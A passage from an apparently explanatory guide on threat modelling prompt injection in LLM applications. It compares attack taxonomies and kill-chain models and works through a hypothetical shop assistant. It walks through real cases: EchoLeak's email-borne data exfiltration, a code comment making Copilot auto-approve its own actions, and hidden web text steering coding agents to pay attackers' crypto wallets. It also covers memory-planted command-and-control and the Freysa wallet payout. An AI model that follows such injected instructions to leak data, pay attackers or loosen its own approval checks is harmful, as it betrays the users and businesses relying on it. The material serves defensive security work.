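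A separate experiment tested whether the classes can be detected from the text without labels. An encoder, a model that represents texts as points so that similar ones lie close together, processed the 4,663 benchmark templates with an instruction to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore the topic. A clustering program then grouped the points. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters' agreement with the labels was 0.51, compared with 0.40 for grouping templates by benchmark. But templates from different benchmarks almost never shared a cluster, even when they used exactly the same techniques. So the encoder captured some of how the templates were constructed, but each benchmark's typical wording influenced the clusters more.

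None of this tests the six decisions directly. A direct test would change one part of an injection at a time and measure how often different models comply. Results would probably vary by model, and Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the same forged label may succeed on one model and fail on another.

Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes "a heuristic approximation of the attack space" and treat their coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. A new kind of attack would get its own class only if it worked through a part of the text that no existing class covers, could not be described as a technique of an existing class, appeared in at least three independent sources and needed a different kind of defence. Two classes could also merge if models turned out to handle them in one decision. They accept that combining social engineering with scenario framing would still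 make sense, though it would lose the difference between a reason and a situation. A threat modeller who finds that boundary unhelpful can reasonably use five lines instead of six.

### How mechanisms combine

The median benchmark template uses two classes and three techniques. One or two classes appear in 77% of templates, and no template uses more than five. Almost every injection counts as instruction manipulation, so a template is usually a command with at most one kind of support. The most common support is structural spoofing, which appears alongside instruction manipulation in 1,633 templates, followed by social engineering in 1,360. Obfuscation appears alone in only 4 of the 252 templates that use it, as expected for a class that disguises other content.

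Damianakis and Psounis also analysed thirteen attacks on real products that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. None needed more than three classes. Leaving documented variants aside, four used instruction manipulation alone, six used two classes and three used three. These attacks may be simpler than those a determined criminal would use, because a researcher who has shown that a plain command works has little reason to add to it.

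By contrast, only 23% of the sampled competition templates used one or two classes, and the rest used at least three. The contestants faced working defences and could see which attempts failed, so they probably added mechanisms when simpler attempts didn't get through. However, this evidence comes from one competition, and the sample over-represents entries that triggered the assistant's email tool.

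In either case, a short list still works if it records mechanisms rather than whole attacks. The benchmark templates contain 41 different combinations of classes, or 631 if one distinguishes techniques, but every combination draws on the same six classes. A team can write at most six lines, keep those that matter for a serious threat, and describe a new attack by the lines it uses. For a lightly defended application, one or two lines will usually describe an attack fully. A team with stronger defences should expect attacks that use several mechanisms at once, and should check that a control against one still works when the attacker adds another. For example, obfuscation can get a counterfeit system label past a filter that would have caught the undisguised version.

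### Why frequency does not measure danger

It would be tempting to shorten the list further by dropping whichever mechanisms are rare. The figures from Damianakis and Psounis show why that is risky:

| Mechanism | Benchmark templates (%) | Competition templates (%) | Disclosed attacks (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2 | 98.5 | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3 | 75.6 | 5 |
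| Obfuscation | 5.4 | 68.7 | 1 |
| Social engineering | 29.5 | 66.6 | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 13.6 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Output coercion | 8.4 | 11.8 | 2 |

(Documented variants would add one attack each to structural spoofing and obfuscation in the last column.)

More than two-thirds of the competition templates used obfuscation, but a team that looked only at the benchmarks would drop it first. The benchmark column mostly reflects what researchers decided to write, not what real attackers do. Agent Security Bench alone supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and none of its templates contain social engineering. Without this benchmark, the share of templates that use social engineering rises from 29.5% to about 52%.

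A count also doesn't measure the damage. In one of the thirteen disclosed attacks, a plain instruction in a source-code comment got the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to switch on automatic approval of its own actions. An attacker could then run code on the user's machine. In PIAtlas terms this is about as simple as an injection can be, but it was dangerous because of what Copilot had permission to do and how the text reached it. The disclosed attacks can't be used to rank mechanisms by danger either, because there are too few of them and they are biased towards products connected to tools.

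How much a mechanism matters to the shop therefore depends on the shop's own system. Scenario framing is rare in the competition, where the target was an email assistant, but it might deserve a line for a storytelling app whose users ask for role play all day. (Such an app could hardly forbid personas.)

### How OWASP and MITRE ATLAS divide the same attacks

Two catalogues that security teams use divide prompt injection mainly by how the text arrives. The American non-profit MITRE maintains one of them, ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. It divides "LLM Prompt Injection" into direct, indirect and triggered injection. MITRE's *Triggered* entry covers injections that a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off, often after the attacker has planted the text there.

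OWASP's current entry, LLM01:2026, covers routes including retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning and its saved memory, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing. The 2026 edition added instructions hidden in images or audio. Damianakis and Psounis describe the entry as organised by delivery, propagation and encoding, and find nothing in it that corresponds to social engineering, scenario framing or output coercion. It also has no category for structural spoofing. The ATLAS catalogue as a whole covers more, with a category for structural spoofing and at least some mention of the other five ways.

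These schemes classify attacks by different criteria, so one attack can have a place in each. For example, a product review that imitates a tool result to obtain a refund is structural spoofing with instruction manipulation in PIAtlas, indirect injection in ATLAS and LLM01 in OWASP. If the review takes effect only when a customer asks about a return, it also fits the triggered subdivision in ATLAS. PIAtlas has no separate category for timing, but would treat a condition written into the text as part of the instruction.

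PIAtlas covers spoken instructions and words in a picture, because the model can interpret them as text, but not images subtly altered to steer the model without any readable instruction. A team whose application accepts images would need a separate attack step for those altered images.

For most threat models, it makes sense to word the attack step using a PIAtlas mechanism, note the route beside it, and add the OWASP or ATLAS identifier as a cross-reference. OWASP maps its 2026 risks to ATLAS, which makes this easier. An OWASP identifier should include the edition, because OWASP renumbers its list. Prompt injection has stayed LLM01, but LLM06 changed from excessive agency in the 2025 edition to unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

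## What happens before and after the bypass

Suppose a product review gets the shop's assistant to break its rule about refunds. Before that, somebody had to put the review where the assistant would read it. Afterward, the shop loses money only if the order system accepts the assistant's refund request. The AWS attack step covers one moment in this sequence, so a threat model that stops there omits other points where the shop could notice or block the attack.

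Security teams call the ordered stages of an attack a kill chain. The defence company Lockheed Martin published a well-known version for network intrusions in 2011, and others have since adapted the idea to applications built on LLMs.

### The seven stages of promptware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) argue that attacks called prompt injection increasingly resemble multi-step malware campaigns. They call injected text that works this way promptware. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) explained the kill chain's seven stages for a general audience in an essay of the same title. A later version of the paper classifies 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and the last column below shows how many included each stage.

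| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its rules or trained refusals | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which data, tools and services it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in a memory or data store and returns later | 17 |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
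| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or a payment | 36 |

The AWS line combines the first two stages. "Perform crafted prompt injection" is initial access, and "to bypass system prompt guardrails" is privilege escalation. Separating them can help because a review can sit in the shop's database for months before the assistant reads it, and the assistant may read it without following its instructions.

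The essay describes privilege escalation as jailbreaking. That description is too narrow for the shop, whose refund rule exists only in its system prompt. The paper's table uses the stage more broadly, and most of the entries for it are overridden instructions or bypassed controls. Schneier and colleagues also compare the stage to moving from an ordinary user account to an administrator's. This comparison can mislead, because a model that ignores its rules has the same tools and permissions as before, and any refund limit in the order system still applies.

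An attack can skip the middle stages. Persistence is weaker when the text waits in an email, document or calendar entry, because it takes effect only when the application happens to retrieve it. It is stronger when the model saves the text to a long-term memory that the application adds to every later conversation. Command and control requires some form of persistence and an application that can fetch text from the internet. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against ChatGPT in October 2024. A web page planted an entry in ChatGPT's memory that made it fetch new instructions from a page he controlled, so he could change what it did without attacking it again.

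In the first of two longer attack chains the essay describes, researchers put injected text in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant read the title, then opened Zoom and streamed video from the user's camera. The stored invitation provided persistence, and the move from Calendar to Zoom was lateral movement, but the attack included no reconnaissance or command and control.

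The second chain was a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It began with an email containing injected text, sent to someone who used an LLM to draft replies. When the user asked for a draft, the model included a copy of the injected text along with private data, and the user sent both to the next recipient. The worm depended on people sending these drafts, so a user who read them carefully might have stopped it.

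### How many attacks have four or more stages

In the later version of the paper, the abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but the introduction gives 15. Counting the table row by row gives 22, of which 13 have four stages, nine have five, and none has six or seven. The introduction's 15 matches the number of these attacks from 2025 and January 2026 alone.

The researchers conclude that attacks are going through more stages over time. None of the three cases from 2023 had four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. The share rose from 58% to 71% between the last two periods, a smaller increase than the rise from seven to 15 suggests. The sample also consists of cases the researchers considered prominent, and a longer chain of stages probably makes a demonstration more prominent.

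The totals also depend on how the researchers count stages. Every case includes the first and last stages by construction, so any attack that overrides an instruction already has three. An injected email has a fourth, persistence, because it remains in the mailbox waiting to be retrieved. If that wait did not count as persistence, 17 cases, rather than 22, would have four or more stages.

A short attack chain can still cause a large financial loss. In November 2024, someone got an AI agent named Freysa to pay out about $47,000 from the cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The table lists only three stages for this case: the attacker typed a message, the message bypassed the agent's rules, and the agent transferred the money. A control that only prevents persistence or spreading would not have stopped this attack or the other 13 cases with two or three stages.

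### Whether reconnaissance comes first

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* has five stages, namely recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact, with a loop for attacks that continue. They correspond roughly to the promptware stages as follows:

| NVIDIA's stage | What happens | Nearest promptware stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | The attacker studies the application | None |
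| Poison | The attacker places text where the model will process it | Initial access |
| Hijack | The model reads the text and its output starts to serve the attacker | Privilege escalation |
| Persist | The text survives in a session, memory or shared store | Persistence |
| Iterate or pivot | The attacker changes the agent's goals, sends new instructions or reaches other users | Command and control; lateral movement |
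| Impact | Something outside the model acts on the output | Actions on objective |

NVIDIA puts reconnaissance first because it uses the term for work the attacker does before writing any injected text. The attacker tries to learn how outside data gets into the model, which tools the application uses, where its guardrails are and what it keeps in memory. In the promptware chain, the model does the reconnaissance for the attacker after it has started to comply. Injected text on a public web page might reach a browser, a shopping agent or a coding assistant, so it can help to have the model find out what it is connected to.

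Both kinds of reconnaissance can occur in one attack. Only one of the 36 cases includes reconnaissance, but many of the other 35 attackers had written their text for a particular product, which usually requires knowing something about it in advance. The two kinds leave different evidence. An attacker who probes the shop's assistant sends it odd questions, perhaps over several days and from several accounts. A model doing reconnaissance makes unusual tool calls within a single conversation, and the customer may have asked for nothing unusual.

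NVIDIA's worked example shows how far apart the stages can be. A company's assistant answers questions from a database of internal documents, and an attacker discovers that the database also includes comments from a public developer forum. The attacker posts a comment there containing hidden instructions, and a routine import copies it into the database. Later, someone else asks the assistant about a related subject. The application retrieves the comment along with confidential documents, and the model encodes the documents into a web address in its reply. When the person's browser displays the reply, it contacts the attacker's server and sends it the documents.

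The attacker needed no access to the confidential documents, and the victim asked an ordinary question. The attacker also needed no extra effort for persistence, because the comment will keep working until someone removes it from the database. The model wrote text and the browser sent the data, which shows why NVIDIA locates the impact outside the model.

### Routes into the model's input

A threat modeller can look for delivery routes on the data flow diagram by following every arrow that ends at the model back to the people who could have written the text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that attackers can use either the data or the tools a model draws on, sometimes without any input from the user. Seven routes are worth checking:

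| Route | Who might have written the text | What to look for on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, or someone who made a link that fills in the message | Links and forms that can supply a message |
| Retrieved document | Reviewers, forum users, suppliers, colleagues | Every import into the searchable store |
| Email or invitation | Anyone who knows the address | Mailboxes and calendars the application reads |
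| Web page | The site's owner, a commenter, an advertiser | The code that fetches pages, and how much of each page it passes on |
| Tool result | Whoever wrote the records the tool returns | The return arrow from each tool, not only the request |
| Stored memory | Whoever wrote the text that the model saved | Arrows from the model to a memory and back |
| Another agent | Anyone whose text that agent has read | Messages between agents |

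In real products, the injected text often arrives through ordinary channels. The 36 cases include a public Slack channel, a web form for sales enquiries, a ticket in the project-tracking tool Jira and a bug report on GitHub. None of these looks like a prompt on a diagram, and they are as easy to put on the wrong side of a trust boundary as the shop's reviews.

A third party can also write the user message. In Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot disclosed in January 2026, a link filled in the message for the person who clicked it, so the attacker's text entered by the route for direct injection. A shop that lets links open its assistant with a question already typed should therefore treat that question as untrusted, even if the customer has logged in.

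Text that comes from memory or another agent usually entered the system somewhere else. If the shop's assistant reads a review, saves a note about it and consults the note a week later, the reviewer is the author to consider. The same applies when a research agent summarises a web page for a purchasing agent. A modeller who traces the text back only to the previous component would find only the shop's own software and conclude that the text was safe.

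### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the clearest example of a full attack chain in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Ravia (2025) disclosed the flaw for the security company Aim Labs in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means the victim did not have to click on anything.

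The attack began with a single email from someone with no account at the company. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email evaded the classifier that Microsoft used to catch injected text. Copilot would later retrieve the email for an answer, which would put the email's instructions in the model's input alongside whatever else Copilot had retrieved.

That other material could include confidential company data. Aim Labs calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", because text from an outsider directs what the model does with data the outsider has no right to see. Copilot's strict permission rules do not prevent this, because Copilot was retrieving the data for an employee who was entitled to it.

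The injected text had the model extract the data by putting it into a web address. Willison recognised this pattern from a dozen earlier products, where the attacker's server logged the address when someone followed the link. Microsoft removed links from replies, but the email got round this defence. Microsoft also used a content security policy, which restricts the sites a page may contact. According to The Hans India's *AI Security Alarm*, the policy blocked most unknown sites but trusted Microsoft's own Teams and SharePoint services by default, which gave attackers a way to send the data out.

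Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public register of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's official description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, mentions the injection and the disclosure of data but not which step of the attack the patch removed.

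Knowing which links in the attack chain could have been removed is more useful to a threat modeller. The email had to get past the classifier, enter the same input as private data, produce an address in the reply and reach a server outside the company. Blocking any one of these steps would have stopped this version of the attack. Microsoft had defences at three of the four points, and a single email got past all of them. None of the defences described in these accounts kept outsiders' emails away from private data. A threat model that listed only "bypass system prompt guardrails" would have missed that gap, as well as the sites that the policy trusted.

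### A payment scam aimed at coding agents

Researchers found EchoLeak before it affected Microsoft's customers. In 2026, the security company Zscaler found two campaigns that were already on the live web (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

The first attack used a website that imitated the documentation of a Python software library. The attackers had pushed the site up the search results so that an agent looking for help with a coding task might find it. In parts of the page that people don't see, they instructed AI agents to buy a $3 licence key, which they claimed was needed to fix an error, and to send the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. They also used the site to try to cheat human developers.

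This chain has few stages. The text entered through a web page, and the attack worked only if the agent had access to a means of payment. It needed no stored memory or stolen data because the payment was the objective. The false error is social engineering, and a $3 charge may be too small to attract attention.

Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. The choice of model therefore mattered, but the test can't show how many other people's agents visited the page or paid. Zscaler also doesn't identify a patch that ended the campaign. Unlike EchoLeak, the scam did not depend on a flaw in one company's product, so no single vendor could fix it. Requiring approval before the agent could spend money would have stopped the attack at the last stage.

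The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell agents to treat the fake site as the real one. Two of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference, no model accepted the fake, which broke the chain even though the injected text was still in the input.

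### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) provide the most systematic count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They automatically searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches in groups and, where necessary, one by one.

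The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million pages. The often-quoted total of 15,387 also includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers queried those for known phrases, so that total doesn't measure how common injections are.

Most of the text was not trying to rob anyone. Site operators had put about 80% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often to confuse or turn away programs that collect web pages. One text can have several purposes, and the main ones in the combined set of 15,387 were:

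| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain a system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

About 99% of the injections contained an instruction to abandon the current task. This agrees with Damianakis and Psounis's finding that almost every injection uses instruction manipulation, but it isn't independent support, because the injections were found by searching for phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The search would often miss disguised injections and those in other languages.

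About 70% of the injections were in places a browser never displays, such as page metadata and the technical headers that accompany a page. Whether such text reaches a model depends on how the application's code processes the page. Khodayari and colleagues tested this by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each in four forms. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the raw response including headers. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, which probably makes the instruction look like ordinary content. More than a fifth of the HTML and raw-response runs produced an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, which partly explains the low figures for those two forms.

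Small models given plain text complied most often, at 8%. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the reply does not prove that the attack failed.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that detections in its malicious category of prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and had people review what remained. The malicious category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. It excludes the pranks, advertising and notices to bots that Google also found.

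Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each edition of the archive contains two to three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for differences in size. The malicious examples were mostly crude, and many appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google still expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work. That forecast is plausible, but two measurements three months apart don't establish a trend.

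The security company Forcepoint found more purposeful examples in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten, including one that asked for a secret access key and another with complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggested to its researchers that somebody was using organised tools.

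### From planted text to actual harm

A count of injections measures how much text people have planted, and planting it is only the start of the chain. For texts of one kind, a rough model of the expected loss is

$$\text{expected loss} = N \cdot r \cdot c \cdot a \cdot L$$

where $N$ is the number of times applications fetch a page containing such text, $r$ is the chance that the text survives processing and reaches a model, $c$ is the chance that the model then complies, $a$ is the chance that the application can carry out the action, and $L$ is the average loss when it does. The web scans don't measure any of these. They count pages, and a page that no agent visits contributes nothing to $N$, while one popular page could contribute thousands of visits.

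The experiment by Khodayari and colleagues estimates $c$ for one task, summarising a page, and most of its injections had harmless aims. Zscaler's four models out of 26 give another estimate, for a much more persuasive text but only with Zscaler's own agent. The last two terms depend on the application. Mayur Sewani, who led Forcepoint's work, considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages, and a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

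Low counts don't prove safety either. An attacker with one good target needs only one text, and 13 attempts to obtain secrets could matter more than thousands of requests for nonsense. Both scans also miss most social media, pages behind a login and sites that show the injected text only to AI agents. They miss private channels entirely, since Common Crawl would never include the email used in EchoLeak, a support ticket, a calendar invitation or a document shared between two companies.

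## Choosing threats and writing their attack steps

A threat modeller who combines six mechanisms with seven delivery routes has 42 pairs to consider for the shop's assistant, without counting the different requests the injected text could contain. Few teams would have the patience to record or read them all. The procedure in AWS's guide produces a much shorter list. A team writes a one-sentence statement for each threat it thinks possible, decides which threats matter most, and writes attack steps for at least some of those.

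### Writing the threat statements

AWS uses the same sentence pattern for every threat statement, with five slots to fill in:

| Slot | Opening words | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | "A" | member of the public |
| Prerequisites | "with" | access to the shop's website |
| Threat action | "can" | obtain refunds through the assistant |
| Threat impact | "which leads to" | payments that the shop does not owe |
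| Impacted assets | "negatively impacting" | the shop's money |

An empty slot shows the team what it hasn't worked out yet. If somebody proposes "prompt injection" as a threat, for example, the team still has to decide who would do it and what the shop would lose.

AWS's two example statements describe the same attacker, with the same access, injecting prompts. In one, the application returns other patients' health data, and in the other it deletes the data. These threats are worth recording separately because a database account without permission to delete would prevent the deletion but not the disclosure.

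AWS suggests looking for threats with catalogues such as OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS, or with a framework called STRIDE. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In a common version, the team goes through the data flow diagram one element at a time and considers which of the six could apply. For example, information disclosure at the shop's order lookup could mean that a customer sees someone else's orders, and denial of service at the model could mean that somebody sends so many long messages that the assistant stops responding.

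In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) warns that this method can miss attacks that pass through several components. (He is not the Schneier who co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*.) Schneider imagines a review of a company's AI assistant in which every component passes: access to the mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval system filters its inputs, only authorised staff can change the system prompt, and the tools check permissions. An attack like EchoLeak could still go through all of these components without breaking any of them.

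Schneider addresses this by picking a place where outside text enters and following it through the agent's inputs, planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents. At each point, the team considers what could go wrong and what would happen if the controls failed. The shop could follow a single product review from the database to a refund request. Schneider says STRIDE still works if the team applies it to the whole path.

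### Ranking the statements

AWS mentions likelihood and impact as the basis for ranking but leaves the method to each organisation. Impact is the easier half for prompt injection. A team can assume, as David C advises, that the attacker controls the assistant's tools, and then look at what those tools can do. Likelihood is harder because success rates vary so much with the model and the wording. But the team can at least establish who can get text into the input and what they would gain. The shop's ratings might look like this:

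| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains refunds through the assistant | Medium | High | Anyone can try, and the refund tool pays out real money |
| A customer obtains other customers' addresses and orders | Medium | High | The lookup tool can reach every order |
| Somebody floods the assistant with long messages | Medium | Medium | Customers can still email the shop |
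| A reviewer gets the assistant to recommend a rival | High | Low | Reviews are easy to post, but a lost sale costs little |
| A customer extracts the system prompt | High | Low | The prompt contains no passwords |

With these ratings, the shop would write attack steps for the refunds and the customer data, and keep the other three as statements only.

Numerical scores may not separate the threats any better, even though they look more rigorous. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) scored attacks on a model of a healthcare assistant with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. Many of the attacks scored about 7.5, including prompt injection and tampering with the code that coordinates the assistant's tasks, which need quite different fixes. A team that used these scores to choose its top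 threats would mostly get ties. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the similar scores partly to having selected serious attacks that anyone on the network could attempt and given each the same level of impact. They consider the scores more useful for comparing defences.

### Whether to rank before or after looking for threats

In AWS's risk-last procedure, the team finds threats and then ranks them. In a risk-first analysis, the team decides which assets matter most before it looks for threats, and concentrates on those assets. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches at an automotive company. Seven employees, working in teams, analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours of work, spread over three days in one week.

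Three participants used ordinary STRIDE, going through the diagram element by element and assigning priorities at the end. The other four, one of them a trainee, used a version called eSTRIDE. They marked the important assets on the diagram and recorded how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each mattered. They then followed the high-priority assets from source to destination and skipped threats that would not affect their main security objectives.

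The risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the risk-last team found. The risk-last team was slightly more productive, with 3 correct threats an hour compared with 2.6, but this measure counts every correct threat equally. The teams found almost the same number of threats in total, but half of the risk-last team's were low priority.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in a longer article of the same title, added a second company, which tests self-driving technology. Its participants knew their system well but had little background in security. Two teams of three, each with a student observing, analysed a simulator for testing vehicle components and had about five hours a day. Together, the two comparisons gave these results:

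| | Company A, risk-last | Company A, risk-first | Company B, risk-last | Company B, risk-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Time taken | 3h50 | 5h10 | 7h00 | 5h45 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| High-priority threats per hour | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

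The last row is the number of high-priority threats divided by the time taken, which is the more relevant rate for a team that will write attack steps only for its most serious threats. At company B, the risk-first team did better even though it was the same size as the other team and finished sooner. At company A, the risk-first team had an extra member and more time, which might explain its better result.

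There were only four teams, and how well the members of each worked together could explain much of the difference. Some of the researchers had designed eSTRIDE, and the first author judged which threats were correct, consulting the companies about doubtful cases. Neither system contained an LLM. The results are a reason to mark the valuable assets on the diagram early, but not strong evidence that a team should stop looking elsewhere. At company B, the risk-last team found two high-priority threats that the risk-first team missed.

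### The danger of ranking too early

Shostack objects more broadly to concentrating on high-priority threats in *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post on the Shostack + Friends blog. He accepts that teams must move quickly but calls the idea "worrisome, and quite possibly dangerous". People may give priority to whatever comes to mind first, or stop searching once they have a few serious-looking threats or think they've used up the budget for fixing them. They may also misjudge a threat's likelihood or impact and never return to it.

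Prompt injection tends to come to mind first. A team that has just read about EchoLeak will probably think of hidden text in emails before it thinks of a shop employee with too much access to the order system. Shostack also points out that priorities depend on whose interests count. Academic researchers have written a lot about model theft, which matters greatly to the companies that build models, but he suggests it may matter less than models helping people plan mass shootings.

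His solution is to search in a structured way, for example by applying STRIDE to a data flow diagram, and to leave ranking until the team considers what to do about the threats. AWS's procedure is mostly compatible with this because it uses statements to cover threats broadly and attack steps to examine them in depth. A statement takes a minute or two to write, so the shop can write one for every plausible threat, including those that involve no injection. It can then put the extra effort into attack steps where they seem most worthwhile.

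The risk-first teams had to record which assets mattered and why, so they weren't relying on instinct either. The results from the two companies therefore don't refute Shostack, who mainly criticises priorities that nobody has examined.

A complete list of statements doesn't help if the ratings are wrong. Tuma and colleagues compared the risk-last teams' priority ratings with their own. At company A, where most participants had security training, 73% of the ratings agreed, and the researchers raised another 20%, mostly from medium to high. At company B, only 32% agreed, and the researchers lowered half of the ratings. Inexperienced teams may therefore write attack steps for low-priority threats, while experienced teams may occasionally leave out a serious one. Having two people rate the threats separately and discuss the differences would help. The team should also keep the low-ranked statements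 and the reasons for their ratings, so it can revisit them when the assistant gets a new tool.

### How many attack steps to write

AWS says attack steps are not always necessary for every threat statement, "because there are many ways a threat might actually happen", but it recommends "at least identifying some for your highest-priority threats". It argues that writing down a few different mechanisms helps a team find specific mitigations for each and build several layers of defence. This is one company's advice, and its guide does not compare threat models with and without attack steps.

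Attack steps can be listed even though individual prompts can't, because each step describes a whole class of texts. There are about $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, but far fewer classes. An attacker can combine the six mechanisms in $2^6 - 1 = 63$ ways and deliver each combination by any of seven routes, which gives 441 classes. With five possible requests, such as a refund or another customer's address, there are 2,205 classes, which a short program could print.

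The better reason for a short list is that most of those 2,205 entries would lead to the same few controls. If the order system rejects refunds to people who haven't bought anything, it will do so whether the injected text contained a forged label or an invented emergency. AWS notes that least privilege, giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs, might help with almost every threat. If one control appears in 90% of a team's mitigations, AWS says, implementing it well will reduce the risk of all those threats. But a developer would learn no more from a hundred attack steps that lead to that control than from one.

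### When to stop

A stopping rule follows from this: add an attack step only if it needs a control or a test that the threat model does not yet list. In symbols, let $L$ be the set of controls and tests already listed and $K(a)$ the set that a candidate step $a$ needs. The team adds $a$ only if

$$K(a) \not\subseteq L$$

Every new step then adds at least one control or test, so there can't be more steps than controls and tests. A different wording of the same attack doesn't count as a new test, because a tester can include it among the attempts for an existing test. A new test must either use a different setup, such as another route into the model's input, or exercise a defence that the existing tests don't.

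Suppose the shop has a filter that looks for suspicious English phrases in reviews, and considers these steps for its refund threat:

| Candidate attack step | What it would add | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an emergency in the chat so that the assistant grants an exception | A purchase check in the order system, and a test with persuasive customers | Add |
| Claim in the chat to be a shop manager | Nothing, since the same check and test cover it | Leave out |
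| Put a refund instruction in a product review | A block on refunds while reviews are in the input, and a test using planted reviews | Add |
| Format the review as a tool result | Code that removes counterfeit labels | Add |
| Write the review's instruction in French | A test of whether the filter misses other languages | Add |
| Put the same instruction in a review of another product | Nothing | Leave out |

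The French review is listed as a separate threat only because the shop relies on an English filter. Without the filter, the team could treat French as one more wording for the planted-review test. The right list therefore depends on the shop's defences as well as on the attacks, so another company's list may not suit it.

The final list can also depend on the order in which people think of steps, since a broad step added late may cover everything that two earlier ones did. It's worth reviewing the list at the end and deleting any step whose controls and tests all appear under other steps.

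The rule depends on what the team knows, so a team that has never heard of forged labels won't think of a control for them. The rule can also hide how much depends on a single control. If the purchase check covers nine attack steps and the team records only one, nobody reading the threat model will see that all nine attacks would succeed if the check failed. A note beside the control would be enough to record that.

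### How specific to be

An attack step should be specific enough for a developer to choose a control and for a tester to try it, but general enough that a small change in the attack doesn't make it obsolete. Here are three versions of one step:

| Wording | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Perform prompt injection against the assistant | Too vague: it covers every route and mechanism, so it points to no particular control |
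| Post a five-star review of one kettle, with one particular forged label, requesting £49 for one order number | Too specific: changing the product or the amount would make it a different step but require the same control |
| Format a product review as a tool result so that the assistant requests a refund | About right: it names the route, the mechanism and the effect |

The exact text from the overly specific version might still be useful as a test case, but it doesn't belong in the threat model, where someone would have to update it each time the attack changed.

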